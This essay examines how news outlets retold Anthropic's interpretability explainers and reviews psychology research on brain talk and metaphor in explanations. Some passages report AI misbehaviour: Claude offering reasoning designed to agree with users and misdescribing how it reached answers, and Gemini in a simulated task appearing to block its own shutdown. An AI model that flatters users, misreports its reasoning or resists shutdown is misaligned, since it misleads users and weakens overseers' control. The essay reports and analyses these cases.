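Many people learn about interpretability research from journalists rather than from the developers. A journalist who retells an explainer can change its metaphors and drop its caveats, or go back to the technical paper and restore caveats the explainer left out. The eight publications discussed here include examples of each. They are not a representative sample, and they can't show what their readers came to believe, which would take experiments to find out.

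### From a map of the mind to a scan of the brain

In its 2024 explainer on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic called its set of features a map and didn't mention a brain, a microscope or a scan. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), published the same week, replaced Anthropic's "mind" with "brain" in the headline. VentureBeat wrote about "pathways in the model's brain" and said changing features was "a little like AI mind control". A legal newsletter on JD Supra described the method as "somewhat akin to a CAT scan".

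These changes affect what readers expect. A brain map normally shows where things are, but the features in Sonnet are directions that run across many neurons, so San Francisco has no single location in the model. The CAT scan metaphor also hides the researchers' choice of how many features to look for. The MRI and EEG metaphors in Anthropic's own brochure hide it too, so journalists aren't solely to blame.

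The explainer ends with four caveats, and the three articles kept them to very different degrees.

| Caveat in the 2024 explainer | Axios | VentureBeat | JD Supra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features are a small subset of the model's concepts | Kept | Kept | Only "much work remains" |
| Finding them all would take more computation than training the model | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Researchers still have to find the circuits | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
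| Nobody has shown that the features can improve safety | Implied | Implied | Dropped |

Axios's headline claims more than Anthropic's explainer does, but the article below it is in one respect more cautious, because it also quotes the technical paper's doubt about whether counting the features was "even the right frame", which the explainer omits. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's millions of features with "billions" in the largest models. That number makes the caveat easier to grasp, but the paper contains no such estimate.

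The newsletter on JD Supra goes furthest in attributing agency to Claude. It says amplifying the bridge feature caused Claude "to believe" it was the bridge, and it changes Anthropic's "inner conflict" to "inner ethical conflicts", although the neighbouring features Anthropic lists include relationship breakups and the phrase "catch-22". It also predicts that hackers will "undoubtedly" exploit the harmful capabilities the features point to. Anthropic had written that users can't manipulate models in this way, and that anyone with access to a model's weights already has much simpler ways to remove its safeguards.

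The newsletter then suggests that the research may lead to "direct, feature-level regulation" and give plaintiffs new arguments about the standard of care that developers owe. Such regulation would require features that stay the same from one inspection to the next, which Paulo and Belrose's results make doubtful. A regulator who ordered a company to suppress its "deception" feature might find that the next dictionary had no such feature, or had several. The comparison with a CAT scan makes this difficulty easy to miss, because a second scan of the same patient would show the same organs.

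### Retelling the microscope

Anthropic published its "AI microscope" explainer on 27 March 2025. The same day, Kahn (2025) compared the new tool to fMRI brain scans in his Fortune article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*. He wrote that researchers had used it to answer several key questions about how Claude, "and probably most other LLMs", work. The researchers had studied one production model in depth. Later work on other models supported Kahn's generalization for two-step reasoning from Dallas to Austin, but much less for planning rhymes in advance.

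Kahn also says Claude is capable of "lying about its chain of thought" to please a user. Anthropic wrote that Claude will sometimes "give a plausible-sounding argument designed to agree with the user", which already suggests a purpose. "Lying" also implies that the model had the truth available and concealed it. In the cosine problem, Haiku had no correct answer to conceal, although it misrepresented how it had reached its answer.

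Kahn, however, describes the method's limits more fully than Anthropic's explainer does. Like the explainer, he reports that the method only approximates what happens in the model and that an expert needs several hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words. He adds that it doesn't capture attention, a limit that the explainer omits and that accounts for many of the failures described in the paper. The article's boldest forecast comes from Kahn's interview with Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, who expected that "in another year or two" researchers would know more about how models think than about how people do, "because we can just do all the experiments we want". Jonas and Kording had the same freedom to experiment on their chip, but it wasn't enough for them to understand how the chip worked.

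Three weeks later, Waters (2025), in *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*, kept the metaphor and the caveat that the method captures "only fractions" of the model's internal activity. But he overstated the poetry experiment, writing that Claude works out "entire lines before writing the first word". The researchers had found that Claude planned the last word of a line, not the whole line. Waters also quoted Anthropic as saying "we're dissecting artificial neurons". That sentence is not in the explainer, so it may be a paraphrase or come from another text. It also describes the method incorrectly, since the method looks for features rather than single neurons.

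Neither the two articles nor the explainer mentions that the paper reports success on about a quarter of prompts. The two articles that added missing caveats could do so because Axios quoted the paper and Kahn talked to a researcher. Journalists in a hurry are likely to rely on the explainer, so the public may never learn what a company leaves out of it.

### Biologists and aliens

In January 2026, MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* included mechanistic interpretability and said that in 2024 Anthropic had announced "a kind of microscope" for looking inside Claude. Google DeepMind used almost the same phrase in 2024, but Anthropic's explainer from that year doesn't contain the word "microscope", which the company adopted in 2025. The error is minor, but it makes the history look simpler than it was. The magazine also says that Anthropic took the research "to another level"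 in 2025 "using its microscope", which suggests that the company had improved a single tool, although the 2024 map and the 2025 graphs came from different ones.

The same issue contains a long feature by Will Douglas Heaven, "The new biologists", about researchers who study language models as if they were "city-size xenomorphs". Heaven writes that Anthropic's sparse autoencoders should respond to any prompt "more or less in the same way" as the original model. This again confuses sparse autoencoders with the replacement model of 2025. Only the replacement model can answer prompts, and without corrections its answers often differ from the original's.

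Like "grown", the alien metaphor can mislead readers about who is responsible for a model, because no human designs or trains an alien. But it also discourages them from assuming that a model is like a person, and some of Heaven's examples do this very well. In one, Anthropic's researchers found that one part of Claude represents that bananas are yellow, while another represents that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. A model built this way can contradict itself without having changed its mind. Batson compares it to a book that recommends pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17, and he answers "It's a book!" to anyone who asks what the book really thinks.

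In a simulated task, Google's model Gemini seemed to prevent people from turning it off. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated and concluded that it was "just confused about what was more important". When they told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, it allowed the shutdown. "Confused" still describes a mental state, but it attributes much less to the model than a wish to survive would, and the researchers could test this explanation by making the instructions clearer.

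MIT Technology Review kept the main caveats. Heaven writes that the models reveal "only a tiny fraction" of their processes, and that excitement about explaining them completely has faded. He also reports Nanda's objection that Anthropic is only learning about "clone models", not the ones that people use. This objection is fair when an explanation is based only on the clone model, but it is too strong for the Dallas example, because the researchers tested that explanation by changing the Texas features in Haiku itself.

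TechSpot then retold the magazine's article. It mentioned that Anthropic studied "stand-ins" but left out Nanda's objection and the comparison with a book. Heaven had written that Anthropic identified "a part" of the model associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. TechSpot turned this vague word into a location, writing of concepts in "particular regions inside a model". The only limitation it kept was a general statement, near the end, that none of the tools completely explains how the models work.

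Quanta Magazine uses vivid comparisons but also describes the limits of the research. It compares editing a model's parameters to "ultra-targeted brain surgery", with a scalpel that can alter single neurons, and warns in the next paragraph that the results of such experiments aren't always straightforward. It compares the models' arbitrary choice of procedures to a person who checks the weather before brushing their teeth because they always use a hot pink toothbrush on rainy days. It also quotes Asma Ghandeharioun of Google DeepMind as saying that many things that seem like they "should definitely be true" turn out not to be. Quanta had an advantage over the other publications here because it was explaining a field of research and didn't have to present one company's announcement as news.

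### Does brain talk make explanations more convincing?

Psychologists have tested whether people become less critical when an explanation mentions the brain. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave participants short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, the first of their three experiments involved 81 people with no expertise in the subject. Good explanations gave a mechanism for the phenomenon, while bad ones only restated it. The researchers also wrote a version of each with neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation, making four combinations.

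*Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying and had no effect on good ones. Students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience class responded in much the same way. In a later study, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that the effect did not depend on jargon or on the length of the explanations, which might have made them seem more thorough.

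According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the neuroscience was irrelevant mainly because it restated the description in terms of the brain. Explanations of language models can do the same, for example when someone says that Claude wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge because its bridge feature was active. If the only evidence for the label is that the feature is active on text about the bridge, the explanation merely repeats that Claude wrote about the bridge. It becomes a real explanation when researchers amplify the feature and the bridge turns up in unrelated conversations. The paper also mentions evidence that people like explanations better when they include an empty label, which is a reason to be careful with feature names.

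Weisberg's researchers chose neuroscience that they knew to be irrelevant, whereas the features in a well-tested circuit are the substance of the explanation. The result therefore doesn't imply that any mention of a model's internals is a trick. If the effect carries over to AI, it will do the most harm where the evidence is weakest, because the bad explanations benefited from the added neuroscience and the good ones didn't.

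The evidence on brain images has held up less well. Also in 2008, McCabe and Castel reported three experiments on whether such images make research more credible. According to *Empirical neuroenchantment*, people saw more scientific merit in cognitive research presented with a colourful brain scan than with a bar graph or text alone. But Michael and colleagues (2013) failed to replicate the finding, as did another review and several studies listed in *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*.

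According to *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias*, findings on the persuasiveness of brain images are mixed overall. One study it discusses suggests that complex-looking images are more persuasive than simple ones, but that study didn't test whether either kind is more persuasive than no image. A picture may add little if the text has already mentioned the brain. On this evidence, a sentence such as "we scanned the model's brain" is more of a concern than the colourful diagrams beside it.

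### Beasts, viruses and crime policy

The references to the brain in Weisberg's experiments were literal, not metaphorical, because the explanations were about the human mind. In the best-known experiments on metaphor, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. All the students saw the same crime statistics, but half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, while the others read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood.

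When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed social reforms, such as better education. Only 3% named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report. Most pointed to the statistics, which couldn't have caused the difference because both groups read the same ones.

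In a second experiment, a single word was enough to produce a similar gap. The gap disappeared when people only had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a version with no metaphor, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. It also disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next. If that applies to writing about AI, the order of an explainer matters. Anthropic put "mapping the mind" in the title of its 2024 explainer and the warning about the small subset of concepts near the end.

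Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found an effect even when people chose from a list of measures. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated this design with several improvements. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem". They also wrote a version of the crime report without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could support either metaphor. In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's preferences both before and after reading.

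They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four studies. The first three had about 250 people each, too few to rule out a small effect, so they ran the fourth with 1,026.

| Experiment | Answers counted | Task | Beast | Virus | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, first | 455 | Propose a solution | 74% | 56% | – |
| 2011, second | 246 | The same, with a one-word metaphor | 71% | 54% | – |
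| 2011, fourth | 178 | Choose an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% | – |
| 2011, fifth | 172 | The same, with the metaphor last | 31% | 36% | – |
| 2014, fourth | 1,026 | Rank five measures | 53% | 55% | 56% |

(The percentages are the share of people who favoured enforcement. For 2014, they refer to first choices. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.)

Simply reading about crime shifted people's preferences towards enforcement, whichever version they read. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. Steen and colleagues conclude that metaphors may still matter under particular conditions.

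The difference in tasks could explain part of the disagreement. Someone who has to think of a solution may choose what the metaphor suggests, while someone choosing from a list sees the alternatives. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 2013 experiments also used a list. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reported that opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime, but that the metaphors still had an influence. They recommended measuring current public opinion and carefully controlling the materials. The largest experiment found no effect, and the positive results come from the team that made the original claim, so it would be unwise to assume that one word in a headline changes what readers want done about AI.

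### An experiment on the microscope

None of these experiments used a description of a language model, so they offer good reasons to test the microscope, map and MRI metaphors but no direct evidence that any of them misleads readers. A direct test could use four versions of the same account of circuit tracing. One would call the tool a microscope, one a map and one an MRI scan, and the fourth would call it "a more readable substitute, trained to imitate part of the model". As in the study by Steen and colleagues, comparison with the literal version would separate the effect of the metaphor from the effect of reading about the research.

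The experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus could show that a metaphor changed people's opinions, but not that it made them wrong, because crime policy has no agreed right answer. Readers' answers to questions about circuit tracing can be checked against the technical paper, so a similar experiment could test whether a metaphor misleads them.

| | Question for readers | Answer the evidence supports |
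|---|---|---|
| Certainty | If the method finds no dangerous mechanism, how much safer is the model likely to be? | Only slightly |
| Agency | When Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, did it know the description was wrong? | The researchers didn't test this |
| Coverage | For how many short prompts in 100 would researchers get a satisfying picture? | About 25, on the paper's rough estimate |

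The experiment would have to be fairly large. To compare two groups in which shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> give a wrong answer, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \, \left[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The first *z* depends on the risk of a false alarm the researchers accept, and the second on the chance they want of detecting a real difference. With the usual values of 5% and 80%, they are 1.96 and 0.84. If 50% of readers of the literal version and 60% of readers of the microscope version answered wrongly, each group would need about 385 people. An 18-point gap like the one in the first crime experiment would need about 106 per group. Comparing each of the three metaphors with the literal version takes three tests, and the Bonferroni correction, which would have removed the false alarms in the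 salmon study, raises the group size from 385 to about 513. The four groups would then need about 2,050 people in total.

A follow-up study could include the caveat that the method works on about a quarter of prompts, placing it at the beginning for some readers and at the end for others. This would show whether caveats are less effective in their usual place.

Researchers should also test whether metaphors help. For the rabbit couplet, they could tell one group of readers that Haiku "plans" its rhymes, and another that a pattern for "rabbit" is active at the line break and affects the words that follow. They could then ask both groups what happens to the rest of the line when someone suppresses the pattern, and whether the same thing happens in every poem. The first group might do better on the first question, as Dennett's defence of mental language would suggest, but worse on the second,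 because people who plan their rhymes usually do so every time. Anthropic's researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. If both results held, an explainer could keep the verb "plans" and give that figure in the same sentence.
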